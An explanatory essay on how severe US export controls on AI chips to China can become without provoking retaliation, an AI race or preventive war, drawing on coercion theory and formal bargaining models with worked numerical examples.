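# Calibrating sanctions and export controls between rivals: slowing AI development without provoking a race or an attack

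## What AI chip controls are and why their severity matters

An AI chip control is a government rule that bans the sale of processors used in modern artificial intelligence to particular buyers or countries, or requires sellers to apply for a licence first. It is a type of export control, which is in turn a type of sanction, meaning any economic restriction that one state imposes on another for political or security reasons. The United States has applied broad chip controls to China since October 2022, hoping to keep China behind in a technology that both governments expect to matter for their militaries and economies.

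But a state that sees a rival pushing it into decline may act while it still can, by retaliating against the rival's trade, speeding up its own AI programme or, at worst, going to war. Nobody has established how severe a control can become before it has these effects.

### Where the chips come from

Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of multiplications and additions over data, adjusting the model's internal values a little each time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work far better than ordinary processors because they do thousands of calculations at once instead of a few. Developers link tens of thousands of GPUs in a data centre, so the memory beside each chip and the connections between chips matter almost as much as the chips themselves. The same hardware then runs the finished model for users.

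*AI compute* is the usual name for this processing power. More of it allows a larger model, a shorter training run or more copies of a model running at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if copies of a model working as agents can do the work of employees, a country's stock of chips will start to matter the way the size of its workforce used to. That is a forecast, but it explains why governments have begun to treat processors somewhat as they once treated uranium.

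US export rules grade chips by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which is widely used in AI data centres, does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is close to 15,800.

No single firm makes such a chip from start to finish. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the most widely used ones but owns no factory that could produce them. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. American firms dominate chip design software, South Korean firms lead in the high-bandwidth memory that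 feeds data to the chips, and Japanese firms supply much of the remaining equipment and many of the chemicals.

At several of those steps a buyer has only one or two possible sellers, so a government can restrict a whole country by controlling a handful of companies. A government that stops ASML from shipping its best machines to China does not need to police thousands of traders, because no other company sells such machines. A new competitor would have to reproduce decades of work in optics and precision engineering.

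Washington can also reach companies outside its borders. Under the foreign direct product rule, a good made abroad falls under US law if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export rules, turned this device on suppliers of the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and widened it in 2024 to more chips and chipmaking equipment. Allies still have to be brought along. Senators introduced a bill in April 2026 that would, as FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes it, tighten the limits on chipmaking equipment and align the Netherlands and Japan with them. (FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington think tank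 that favours a hard line on China.)

Controls weaken further down the supply chain, because few firms can make an advanced chip but many can buy, resell or house one. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of chip importers after Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips. Chinese companies then rented computing time in data centres built in those countries.

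The US rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips and the tools for making them, and BIS said its 2023 revisions likewise aimed to limit both what China can buy and what it can manufacture for itself. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that since 19 November 2026 suppliers have also needed a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre giving Chinese companies remote use of more than 12 million TPP, a little over 750 H100s. BIS has also loosened some controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, moved certain chips for China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Morrison Foerster nonetheless sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls.

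### What a sender can want

The *sender* is the state that imposes a sanction, and the *target* is the state it sanctions. For chip controls, the sender is usually the United States and the target is China, though the roles reverse when China withholds the rare earth magnets that American manufacturers need.

*Severity* means how much a sanction reduces the target's expected future power or income, and how fast. A ban on every AI chip and the tools for making them is severe, while a ban on only the best chip is mild if last year's model stays on sale. The text of a rule can be a poor guide to its severity. After BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022, the company slowed the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions to China as the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the H800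 for its language model.

A sender can use the same ban for different ends. In *deterrence*, a state threatens harm to stop another from starting something. Washington might announce, for example, that all chip sales will end on the day China blockades Taiwan. In *compellence*, the harm comes first and lasts until the target changes course. Washington might withhold chips until Beijing let inspectors into its largest data centres. *Denial* reduces what a rival can do, without requiring any decision from it. For instance, the sender could keep lithography machines out of Chinese factories so that they cannot make advanced chips. Deterrence and compellence work only alongside *assurance*, a believable promise to withhold or lift the harm if the target complies, such as a promise to resume chip sales once the inspectors have reported and to continue them afterwards.

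American chip controls mostly aim to deny China technology. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, explained why in a 2022 speech quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*. He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, and should now keep "as large of a lead as possible". The tone in Congress was much the same four years later. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as protection for America's lead in "the AI race" and made no demand of Beijing.

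US officials object to Chinese conduct, especially the military use of civilian technology, but they have not listed steps that would end the controls, so China cannot win relief by meeting set demands. The two governments do bargain over some individual restrictions. In July 2025 BIS dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. Beijing rejects any distinction between limiting its capabilities and coercing it. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, a foreign ministry spokesman calls the November rule a typical act of "economic coercion".

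### Preemptive and preventive attack

Writers on this subject often confuse preemptive and preventive attacks. A *preemptive* attack responds to an attack that the striker believes is imminent. China would be preempting if it hit American airbases because it had seen bombers fuelling for a raid on its data centres. In a *preventive* attack, the striker expects to be in a worse position later and prefers to fight now. An invasion of Taiwan in 2027 would be preventive if Beijing launched it because it expected a shortage of compute to leave its forces outclassed by 2035.

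Most writing on "preemptive" escalation over chips actually describes preventive attack. The distinction matters because a hotline or a visible stand-down of forces can calm a government considering a preemptive strike because it fears a raid this week, but does little for one considering a preventive strike because it correctly believes it is losing ground every year.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that leaders who fear a rival's decisive lead in AI may turn to preventive action, including sabotage and attacks on data centres, and they cite precedents from the early nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so a motive for preventive attack does not always lead to one. In both cases the feared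 rival was growing stronger by its own efforts, whereas chip controls would give the motive to a state that another state is deliberately weakening.

### Too mild and too harsh

Suppose that China is gaining on the United States in AI and Washington imposes a weak control to slow it down. Chinese firms buy the next-best chip or rent the better one abroad, and the gap closes on nearly the same date. The United States has given up sales and goodwill for almost nothing, and it now has a motive to act preventively because it is still losing its lead. It may even have made things worse, because a weak control still gives China a good reason to stop relying on foreign suppliers. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, comes close to this conclusion about the actual policy. It finds that the controls have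 made limited progress in constraining China's AI and high-end chips and have clearly accelerated its drive for self-reliance.

A harsh control creates the opposite problem, because it can give the target a reason to attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states divide something worth 100 according to their relative power, and the target gets 50 today. A war today would also bring it 50 on average, minus 20 for the destruction, which leaves 30. If the control will cut the target's peacetime share to 40, the target does better to accept it. If the share will fall below 30, say to 20, it does better to fight now.

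Both sides would gain from avoiding that war. The sender could promise the target 35 for good, which would leave the target better off than fighting. But the promise has to hold in later years, when the target is weaker and the sender could simply take more. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself not to use that strength.

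The break-even point falls as the cost of war rises, and between two states with nuclear weapons that cost could be enormous. If it is 45 instead of 20, the target should accept any share above 5, which leaves room for very severe controls. But the target decides based on the share it expects, and its leaders may expect worse than the sender intends. A modest rule can frighten them more than a harsh one if they think the modest rule is the first of many and the harsh one is final.

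The speed of the decline also matters. A decline that takes fifteen years gives the target a chance to build its own chip industry or to wait for a friendlier government in Washington. Even an overnight ban would take effect gradually, because a ban on new sales does not switch off the chips already running in Chinese data centres. The target would fall further behind as the sender's machines improved, and it might decide to act during those years.

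### Retaliation, racing and attack

A target can react in ways that differ greatly in cost, and commentary often runs them together as "escalation".

*Economic retaliation* means answering a trade restriction with another, or making it harder for the sender's companies to do business. It is the reaction with the most evidence. The Congressional Research Service lists Chinese export controls on germanium, gallium and rare earth magnets among the responses to US chip policy, along with antitrust action against American semiconductor firms. China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures the day after BIS released the November 2026 rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

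*Racing* means speeding up a programme, at the expense of caution or other goals, because a rival might get there first. A Chinese laboratory would be racing if it skipped months of safety tests to train its next model before it ran short of chips. Building domestic chip factories is expensive but need not reduce caution about AI, so the acceleration that CSIS describes is at most indirect evidence of racing.

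*Armed attack* covers an invasion or blockade of Taiwan and a strike on data centres. Covert sabotage of a rival's training run is a borderline case; Hendrycks and colleagues place it on the same scale as physical strikes.

Evidence about one of these reactions is weak evidence about the others. Proof that China restricted magnet exports in response to a chip rule does not show that a harsher rule would lead it to invade Taiwan. One reaction can even substitute for another. A government that can hurt its rival effectively through trade has less need of its army, and a control severe enough to leave a target without the compute to race might strengthen its motive to fight.

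### The kinds of evidence

Since the early Cold War, theorists of coercion have studied how threats and promises work between states. Researchers have used formal models, which are mathematical games without human players, to derive from stated assumptions when a declining state would fight or race. They have also put people in the position of the two sides in laboratory games, survey experiments and wargames, where participants make real choices without real stakes. Historians and statisticians have studied sanctions that preceded wars, and the most familiar case is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. The chip controls themselves provide the most direct evidence, but it covers only one pair of rivals over four years, during which the policy kept changing.

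Chip controls have never caused a war, so every estimate of that danger is an extrapolation from something else, such as past restrictions on oil, the decisions of players in a game rather than a Politburo, or a model built on a few assumptions.

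## Coercion theory: threats, denial and assurances

The American economist Thomas Schelling coined the word *compellence* in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He argued that a state trying to compel another usually has to start the harm straight away, because a threat to begin later is hard to believe.

One of Schelling's examples resembles an export control. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and had warned that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left the valley. The French depended completely on those supplies, and they gave way. Truman had asked for one visible act that the French could perform quickly, and he had no reason to keep withholding supplies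 from an ally once it complied.

Washington's chip controls also work by cutting off supplies, but they meet few of Schelling's other conditions for compellence.

### What China would have to do

The target has to know what the sender wants. Schelling points out that an order to stop is easy to understand, whereas an order to cooperate leaves open how much cooperation is enough. In the Cuban missile crisis, he notes, Washington knew exactly what it wanted removed and had a reasonable idea of how to verify it. When it bombed North Vietnam, it may not have known which kinds of help to the Vietcong mattered most, or how much control Hanoi had over them. Without published terms, the closest thing to an American demand on Beijing is the complaint about the military use of civilian technology, and such a demand would be more like the Vietnamese case. Beijing would struggle to satisfy it, because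 someone would have to decide which companies and contracts count, and someone would have to check.

A compellent threat also needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it no longer has to. The chip controls have no deadline, and since October 2022 China has been building the industry that would make compliance unnecessary.

The sender must also be able to bear its own losses for as long as the target holds out. The controls do better on this condition, because lost chip sales hurt Nvidia far more than they hurt the US government. Chinese limits on rare earths, however, have made the controls more damaging to the United States.

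Finally, the harm has to stop when the target complies. BIS could repeal a licence rule quickly, but nobody can recall a chip after delivery. Suppose China admitted inspectors to its data centres, received a hundred thousand GPUs and then expelled the inspectors. Washington could renew the ban, but the GPUs would keep running. Washington would therefore want a long record of inspections before it shipped anything, while Beijing would want the chips first. Schelling observed that if compliance means lasting good behaviour, the sender needs either a guarantee or pressure it can resume.

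Even a clear demand can fail because meeting it looks like surrender. Schelling thought the bombing of North Vietnam might increase Hanoi's desire to comply but also make complying harder. A vague or private demand can be less embarrassing to meet, so American officials may have terms in mind even though they have published no list. But officials who were negotiating quietly would be unlikely to say in public that they want the largest possible lead.

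The July 2025 bargain over chip-design software and rare earth magnets worked roughly as Schelling describes, in that both governments could specify the concessions required and make them quickly. But China's concession was to ease one of its own restrictions, and it did not involve China's AI programme.

### The assurance dilemma

If Washington did publish a demand, China would still have to believe that the controls would end once it complied. In *The Assurance Dilemma*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) calls a promise to stop after compliance *coercive assurance*. He argues that whatever a state does to make its threat credible and severe tends to make this promise less credible. A powerful state can carry out its threat, but little prevents it from continuing the punishment after the target gives in. A president who has Congress write sanctions into law shows resolve, but may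 then need Congress to lift them.

A made-up example shows how this could limit severity. Suppose China would lose 10 by meeting an American demand and 40 if a control stays in place. Beijing is sure the control will stay if it refuses, and thinks there is an even chance it will stay if it complies. Complying reduces the expected loss from the control by 20, which is more than the 10 lost by meeting the demand, so Beijing complies. Now suppose Washington doubles the control's severity, raising the loss to 80. Chinese leaders conclude that a government willing to go this far will probably never stop, and they put the chance that the control stays at 95 per cent even if they comply. Complying now reduces the expected loss by only 4, which is less than the 10 lost by meeting the demand, so Beijing refuses.

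The result depends on how far trust falls. If trust had stayed at one half, doubling the severity would have doubled the benefit of complying. Pauly accepts that severity can make up for some lack of assurance, because targets will take a bigger risk of being cheated to escape a worse punishment. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to the same book, he reports that Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, after the US invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. The concession was partial, and some of the work moved underground.

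Even a sincere sender may punish a target that has complied, for example if it has tied several demands to one punishment and meeting one of them brings no relief. Pauly finds that South Africa's apartheid government saw no point in yielding on its nuclear programme while sanctions over apartheid would continue. The United States has complaints against China about trade, espionage and human rights as well as military technology, and a concession on one would not resolve the others.

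Other actors may also be able to punish the target, whatever the sender has promised. Congress can legislate controls that a president would rather trade away, and the next president can reverse the bargain. The Dutch and Japanese governments have their own export rules for chipmaking machines. Pauly thinks relief from sanctions is especially hard to promise because sanctions are already in force during negotiations and the sender must act to remove them, whereas a sender threatening military force often only has to hold back.

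A concession can also give the sender new information. Inspectors who counted the chips in Chinese data centres might find more than Washington expected, or find smuggled ones, and either discovery would be an argument for tighter controls. Saddam Hussein had a similar worry. Pauly used recordings of Saddam's meetings to show that Iraq's disclosures in the 1990s tended to match what it thought its opponents already knew. Saddam eventually told his advisers that sanctions would continue with or without inspectors, and Iraq stopped making concessions.

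Beijing can also look at how Washington has treated states that did make a deal. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and American and British airpower helped to topple Muammar Qaddafi eight years later. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018. This record does not rule out a bargain, since Iran signed knowing what had happened to Qaddafi. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) treats the Iranian negotiations as evidence that careful assurance can work. The Obama administration separated its nuclear demands from its complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and arranged limits on Congress's ability to obstruct sanctions relief.

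Pauly's four main cases all concern nuclear programmes in countries much weaker than the states that threatened them. China can retaliate if Washington breaks its word, which gives Washington a reason to keep it. By Pauly's reasoning, the dilemma should be less acute between states of similar strength.

That helps little when a control is meant to preserve a lead. Even if China split its AI companies from its army, admitted inspectors and stopped every cyberattack, resuming chip sales would still shrink the US lead. The control would lose its purpose only if China caught up or stopped trying to. Since no other concession would bring relief, China has no reason to make one.

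### Why rivals concede so little

Threats often fail even when the sender is strong. In the counts that Pauly collects, US threats succeed 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on the method, and threats by stronger states in general succeed 36 per cent of the time. Weak assurance is only one possible reason. Sechser suggests in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that strong states ask for too much. In his model, a sender makes a single demand without knowing how much the target will tolerate. More military power makes the sender more willing to risk a large demand, which the target is more likely to refuse. He illustrates this with Stalin, who was sure that Finland would not dare to resist in 1939, barely softened his demands for territory and ended up in a damaging war. An American government confident in its control over chips could make the same mistake, even if its promises were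 believable.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner offers an explanation that fits rivals in particular in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999). He compares two cases from the early 1990s in which the milder measure, applied to a friend, achieved more. Sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait cost the country about half its pre-war national product, but Iraq gave up no Kuwaiti territory until an army drove it out. The United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, and a new Israeli government agreed to freeze new settlements.

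Drezner argues that rivals sanction each other more readily than friendly states do but gain less from it, because they worry more about future disputes with each other. A sender that expects many such disputes is more willing to impose sanctions, even costly ones, because it values weakening the target and looking tough. The target expects those disputes too, and fears that any concession now will weaken its position later.

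Drezner also predicts that the outcome depends on how the costs are divided. When a sanction hurts the target much more than the sender, the target makes significant concessions if the two states expect little conflict, and moderate ones if they are rivals. When the costs are nearly equal, states that expect little conflict do not impose sanctions, while rivals impose them anyway and win only minor concessions. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) reports strong statistical support for the theory.

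Washington and Beijing expect more disputes, and compute would matter in them. Agreeing to cap the size of its data centres would hurt China now and leave it weaker in the next negotiation. A harsher control would widen the gap between China's costs and those of the United States, which on Drezner's account should produce larger concessions. But if it also convinced Chinese leaders that a long conflict was coming, they would see more to lose by conceding. Chinese restrictions on rare earths narrow the gap in costs by hurting American manufacturers.

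### Whom the pressure should hurt

Drezner treats the target as a single actor. In *Optimal Compellence*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2023) divide it into a leader and a representative citizen, and ask which of them the sender should hurt. *Targeted* measures, such as freezing the elite's assets, harm the leader by an amount *t*. *Comprehensive* measures, such as a trade embargo, harm the citizen. The sender lifts both if the country cooperates, for example by giving up a weapons programme.

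The leader makes a private gain from refusing, such as prestige, and only he knows its size. The sender is either a dove, who wants peace, or a hawk, who will exploit the country once it has cooperated. The leader knows which, but the citizen does not. The leader always refuses a hawk because exploitation would, by assumption, hurt him more than the sanctions do. He cooperates with a dove if *t* exceeds his private gain, which happens with probability *F(t)*.

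The citizen can attempt an uprising, which succeeds with probability *α* and leads to cooperation. This is risky because the sender might be a hawk, so she attempts it only if she thinks the leader is probably refusing for selfish reasons. If he refuses even when targeted measures hurt him badly, he may well be protecting the country, so she rallies behind him. Targeted measures thus undermine comprehensive ones, and the sender should not use both at full strength unless it can inflict enough hardship to provoke an uprising anyway.

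That leaves the sender with two sensible policies. It can use the harshest targeted measures, *T*, and no comprehensive ones, in which case a dove obtains cooperation with probability *F(T)*. Or it can use the harshest comprehensive measures and limit targeted ones to a level *τ* at which the citizen is still willing to rise up. The probability is then *α + (1 − α)F(τ)*. For example, if *F(T)* is 0.5 and *F(τ)* is 0.2, provoking an uprising is better only when *α* exceeds 0.375. Uprisings rarely succeed in highly authoritarian countries, so Baliga and Sjöström recommend targeted measures there.

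ProMarket's *How to Optimize Russian Sanctions* (2022) applies this thinking to the sanctions on Russia and calls them "the worst of both worlds" because they spared key sectors such as oil and gas but were prominent enough to make Russians rally behind their government.

Chip controls fit neither category well. They do not affect Politburo members' personal finances, and few Chinese households suffer when a laboratory has fewer GPUs. The leader's response to a hawk still applies, however. If Chinese leaders believe that Washington would exploit their weakness, the model implies that they will refuse at every level of pressure it allows, so more severity achieves nothing. The model cannot show when severity becomes dangerous, because its target is a minor power with no option to retaliate, race or attack.

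### Controls as denial

Most of these difficulties disappear if Washington does not need China to decide anything. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, separates coercion from what he calls brute force, which includes denial. The two often differ in purpose. A government that uses jail to keep criminals off the streets measures success by how many it has caught, while one that uses jail as a threat hopes to catch very few. By the same test, a denial control succeeds every time a chip fails to reach China, while a coercive control succeeds when China gives way and the sales resume.

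Beijing's charge of economic coercion has some scholarly support. The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger count export controls among the threats that powerful countries use to change other countries' behaviour. But Drezner defines economic coercion by a stated political demand, and Washington has attached none to the general controls. Denial is therefore a better description of them, though the bargain over design software shows that Washington will use a particular restriction to coerce when it wants something in return.

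There is a good case for denial. It does not require Beijing to believe a promise or Chinese leaders to submit publicly. Neither the poor record of threats nor Drezner's prediction that rivals concede little counts against it. It may also be less provocative than an ultimatum. Schelling observes that a landlord who turns off the water and electricity avoids the violent response he would meet if he threw the tenant out. The effects of a cut-off build gradually, so there is no obvious moment to start a fight.

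Export controls are a form of brute force, so they cannot obtain anything that requires the other side's help. A shortage of chips may delay a dangerous Chinese model, but it cannot make the laboratory test that model properly or let inspectors in. A rival can also counter brute force with its own strength, although it cannot cancel its own pain by inflicting pain in return. Every advanced chip that a Chinese factory produces therefore directly offsets the controls.

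Denial also uses up a possible deterrent. If Washington has already ended chip sales to China, it cannot threaten to end them in response to a blockade of Taiwan. Schelling thought the power to hurt worked best when held in reserve. Pauly's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* gives a related warning that compellence can undermine deterrence.

A greater worry is that a state facing pure denial can't end the harm by giving in, as a coerced state can. It has to either live with its decline or resist it. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his 2025 book, Pauly argues that defiance carries little extra risk for a target that expects to suffer anyway, and that such targets sometimes lash out, citing Japan's decision to go to war in 1941. He advises governments that really want brute force to stop presenting it as coercion. Doing so would make American policy more honest,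 but it would also confirm to Beijing that no concession will help.

The danger of provoking a race or an attack should be greatest when the sender names no stopping point. Chinese leaders can estimate the loss from a control meant to keep China two years behind, and plan around it. But if the control is meant to give the sender the largest possible lead, every Chinese advance becomes a reason to tighten it, and Chinese leaders may plan for the worst.

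This objection is a deduction, and defenders of the controls can reasonably reply that an unlimited aim does not produce an unlimited effect, especially when Chinese firms can rent chips abroad and buy weaker ones at home. Leaders in Beijing may react to the losses they actually see. How far ahead they look is an empirical question that coercion theory cannot settle.

A sender can, however, limit denial without asking the target for anything. Under the older American policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, China's chips could keep improving as America's did. A return to that policy would reassure Beijing only if Beijing believed it would last. BIS loosened one control and tightened another in 2026, which does not make such a promise easier to believe. Denial can weaken a rival without any assurance, but the sender may still need to offer one to keep the rival from fighting over the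 controls.

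## Formal models of sanction severity, war and racing

*Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) presents a formal model in which a state that is losing its lead can sanction its rival instead of attacking it. In the model, sanctions can prevent a war by making the shift in power more gradual, because a state that expects to decline more slowly has less reason to fight now. Applied to chips, the model suggests that export controls could make the United States less likely to attack China, as well as weakening China.

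McCormack and Pascoe also judge such a sanction against what would have happened without it. If the rival would otherwise have pulled far ahead, the sender can gain from imposing the sanction and still end up worse off than it started. By that standard, China's advances in AI since 2022 don't prove that the controls have failed or succeeded, because nobody can observe how far China would have got with free access to chips.

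A summary for general readers, Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, goes further, reporting that moderate sanctions lower the chance of war, while weak or very harsh ones can raise it. Weak sanctions fail to change the military balance, and very harsh ones can push the target to arm quickly or to attack before the sanctions take effect. The digest calls the research a "war game" between two countries, which is misleading because no people played it.

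The upper limit on severity also has weaker support than the smoothing effect. In their abstract, McCormack and Pascoe claim only that sanctions can smooth a dangerous shift. The claim that excessive severity causes war rests on the digest, which uses sanctions on Iran during the Iran–Iraq War as an example of the safe middle range. But one can derive an upper limit from the standard model of preventive war.

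### When a declining state fights

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of war to one mechanism, in which large, rapid shifts of power make bargains collapse. These include preventive wars and wars that arise when states bargain over something that will affect their future bargaining power, as advanced chips may well do.

Suppose two states compete for something that yields benefits every year, such as influence over East Asia. Let holding all of it from now on be worth 1. The declining state gives the future a weight of *δ*, between 0 and 1, and the present period a weight of 1 − *δ*.

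If the declining state fights today, it wins everything with probability *p*₁ and loses *c*(own) to the fighting whether or not it wins. War is therefore worth *p*₁ − *c*(own) to it.

To prevent the war, the rival can offer the declining state the whole benefit of the present period, worth 1 − *δ*. It can't credibly offer the whole future as well, because by then the declining state's chance of winning will have dropped to *p*₂, and the rival could expect 1 − *p*₂ from a war, minus its own losses from fighting, *c*(other). The rival will never accept less than that, so the declining state can later get at most *p*₂ + *c*(other), which it weights by *δ*.

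Peace is therefore worth at most (1 − *δ*) + *δ*(*p*₂ + *c*(other)). The declining state fights if war today is worth more than that, which after rearranging means:

*p*₁ − *δp*₂ > (1 − *δ*) + *c*(own) + *δc*(other)

The left side grows as the state's future chance of winning falls. The right side contains what restrains the state, which is the compensation its rival can give it now and the two costs of war. If the left side is larger, no deal is good enough, even though both states would lose something by fighting.

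Compensation matters because the rival can hand over only so much in one period. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* likewise attributes preventive wars to a shortage of resources to compensate the declining state. It adds a bond market to the model and finds that the risk of war then depends on the kind of power shift and the conditions for borrowing. In a dispute over chips, the compensation could be non-monetary, such as lower tariffs or a concession elsewhere in Asia.

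### How much room the sender has

The numbers in this example are invented. *δ* is 0.9, which is roughly the weight a government gives to everything more than five years away if it discounts the future by 2 per cent a year. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. The sender would win a war today with probability 0.6, and the target with probability 0.4.

The right side of the formula is then 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.195. The sender fights if it expects its chance to fall below 0.45, which means the target's chance rises above 0.55. The target fights if it expects its chance to fall below about 0.23.

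In a hypothetical case, China's chance would reach 0.60 in five years without controls, which would give the United States a motive to attack. A control that held China's chance to 0.58 would not remove this motive, and one that cut it to 0.20 would give China a motive to attack. Holding it anywhere from 0.23 to 0.55 would keep the peace. This example independently reproduces the digest's pattern of weak, moderate and excessive sanctions.

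However, the formula favors peace by assuming that in later bargaining the weaker state keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. A stronger rival might instead push it down to what it could get from a war, *p*₂ − *c*(own). The weaker state then fights if *p*₁ − *c*(own) exceeds (1 − *δ*) + *δ*(*p*₂ − *c*(own)), and the safe range shrinks to between about 0.33 and 0.45. A control that left China at 0.30 would be safe under the first assumption but dangerous under the second. Washington could therefore impose a harsher control now if it made a believable promise not to exploit its advantage later, although such a promise would be hard to make.

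Nuclear weapons change the result by raising the cost of war. If the cost is 0.3 for each side, the right side of the original formula becomes 0.67, which is more than either state's chance of winning today, so neither fights even if it expects its chance to fall to zero. Under the harsher assumption about later bargaining, the target still never fights, but the sender does if it expects the target's chance of winning to rise above about 0.48. Ruling out war under both assumptions requires a cost of at least 0.5 for each side.

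Two nuclear powers might well put the cost of all-out war above 0.5, but they could also attack in more limited ways, and the model allows only one kind of war with one cost. A government that would never risk its cities over chips might still sabotage a data centre or seize a small island. Each of those acts has its own chance of success and its own risk of escalation, and the cost of a nuclear war is little help in estimating either.

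### Slow declines

Writers who warn of preventive war usually think of a sudden shift in power. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, modeled power shifts lasting any number of periods and found that a relatively slow decline can also cause war if it lasts long enough.

In the example above, suppose each year is a separate period with a discount of 2 per cent. Considering one year at a time, the target fights only if its chance of winning will fall by more than 11 percentage points within that year. A control that lowers this chance by 3.5 points a year is well short of that. Over five years, however, the chance falls from 0.40 to 0.225, below the breaking point of about 0.23. The target would therefore do better to fight today than to stay at peace for all five years, even if its rival gave it all the benefits of those years.

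The speed of the decline still matters. If the same decline took ten years, the sender could provide ten years of benefits before the target reached its weakest point, and under the formula, the target would no longer have a reason to fight. A rule that tightens gradually is therefore safer than one that has the same final effect next year, but only if the sender compensates the target along the way. The United States has not offered China such compensation.

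Krainin also found that a power shift may cause war only after a delay, so the years of peace since October 2022 are weak evidence that the controls are mild enough. China may not yet have reached the point at which waiting becomes worse than fighting, or it may expect its decline to stop.

### Visible controls and hidden programmes

In many models of preventive war, power shifts because one economy grows faster than another. Chip controls can also shift power, but a government decides whether to impose them and how severe to make them.

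Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, studied power shifts that states cause by investing in their militaries. They found that peace prevails when the rival can see the investment, because the threat of a preventive war deters the investor. If the rival can't see it, the investor is tempted to build in secret and reveal the result only once it is complete. Knowing this, the rival may strike without conclusive evidence that the programme exists.

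Export rules are public, so the first of these results suggests that a well-informed sender would stop before the target's breaking point. In the example, Washington would have no reason to push China's chance of winning down to 0.20 if it knew that China would fight at 0.23. A preventive war over an announced control therefore requires a mistake or a factor outside the model. Washington might overestimate how much China will tolerate, or Beijing might expect further restrictions that Washington does not plan. Both mistakes are plausible because neither government publishes its breaking point and each has reasons to exaggerate its resolve.

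China's response to an export control may be much harder to observe than the control itself. Chipmakers have records of chips sold openly but not of smuggled ones, and rented computing time can pass through several companies. Harsher controls give Chinese developers more to gain from smuggling and renting, and may leave Washington knowing less about how much compute they have.

That is dangerous because Washington might attack China over a secret programme that does not exist. In an example using the first set of costs, Washington fears a programme that would raise China's chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.70. Under the formula, Washington has a reason to attack once it thinks the programme is more likely than not to exist, because China's expected chance of winning then exceeds 0.55. Inspections or reliable chip counts could prevent that war without changing the severity of the control.

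### How the target spends its money

In the models discussed so far, the target can only accept a decline or fight, but in practice it can also change its budget. Kustra, in *Economic sanctions as deterrents and constraints*, models a government that divides its income between ordinary consumption and the resources needed for a policy the sender dislikes. The main resource might be fissile material for a nuclear weapons programme, and would be chips for military AI.

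Sanctions can raise the price of those resources, so the target buys less of them and scales back the policy. Kustra finds that only this kind of sanction has an unambiguous effect, except in the very rare case of a good that people buy more of when its price rises.

Sanctions on other goods can backfire. If an embargo meant to stop a nuclear programme raises the price of conventional weapons more than that of nuclear weapons, the target may spend more on its nuclear programme. Sanctions that reduce the target's overall income also have unpredictable effects. Dictators fear coups and revolutions during economic crises, and Kustra notes that they have spent more on their secret police while sanctions were shrinking their economies.

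Under the model, a narrow control is therefore better than a broad one if the sender's only concern is Chinese AI. Making chips and chipmaking tools harder to get raises the price of the resource that AI development needs. Adding bans on consumer electronics or Chinese exports would increase the economic harm, but the government might protect its AI programme and cut something else. Kustra argues that cutting off the foreign components of China's mass surveillance system, built from cameras and facial recognition software, would have prevented its construction and left the authorities with older, more expensive and less effective methods.

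But Washington worries about China's military power as a whole, and chips are only one input to that. A chip control raises the price of one military good but not of its substitutes, so China could buy missiles with money it would otherwise have spent on data centres. Even a narrow control can therefore backfire when judged by its effect on China's overall military power.

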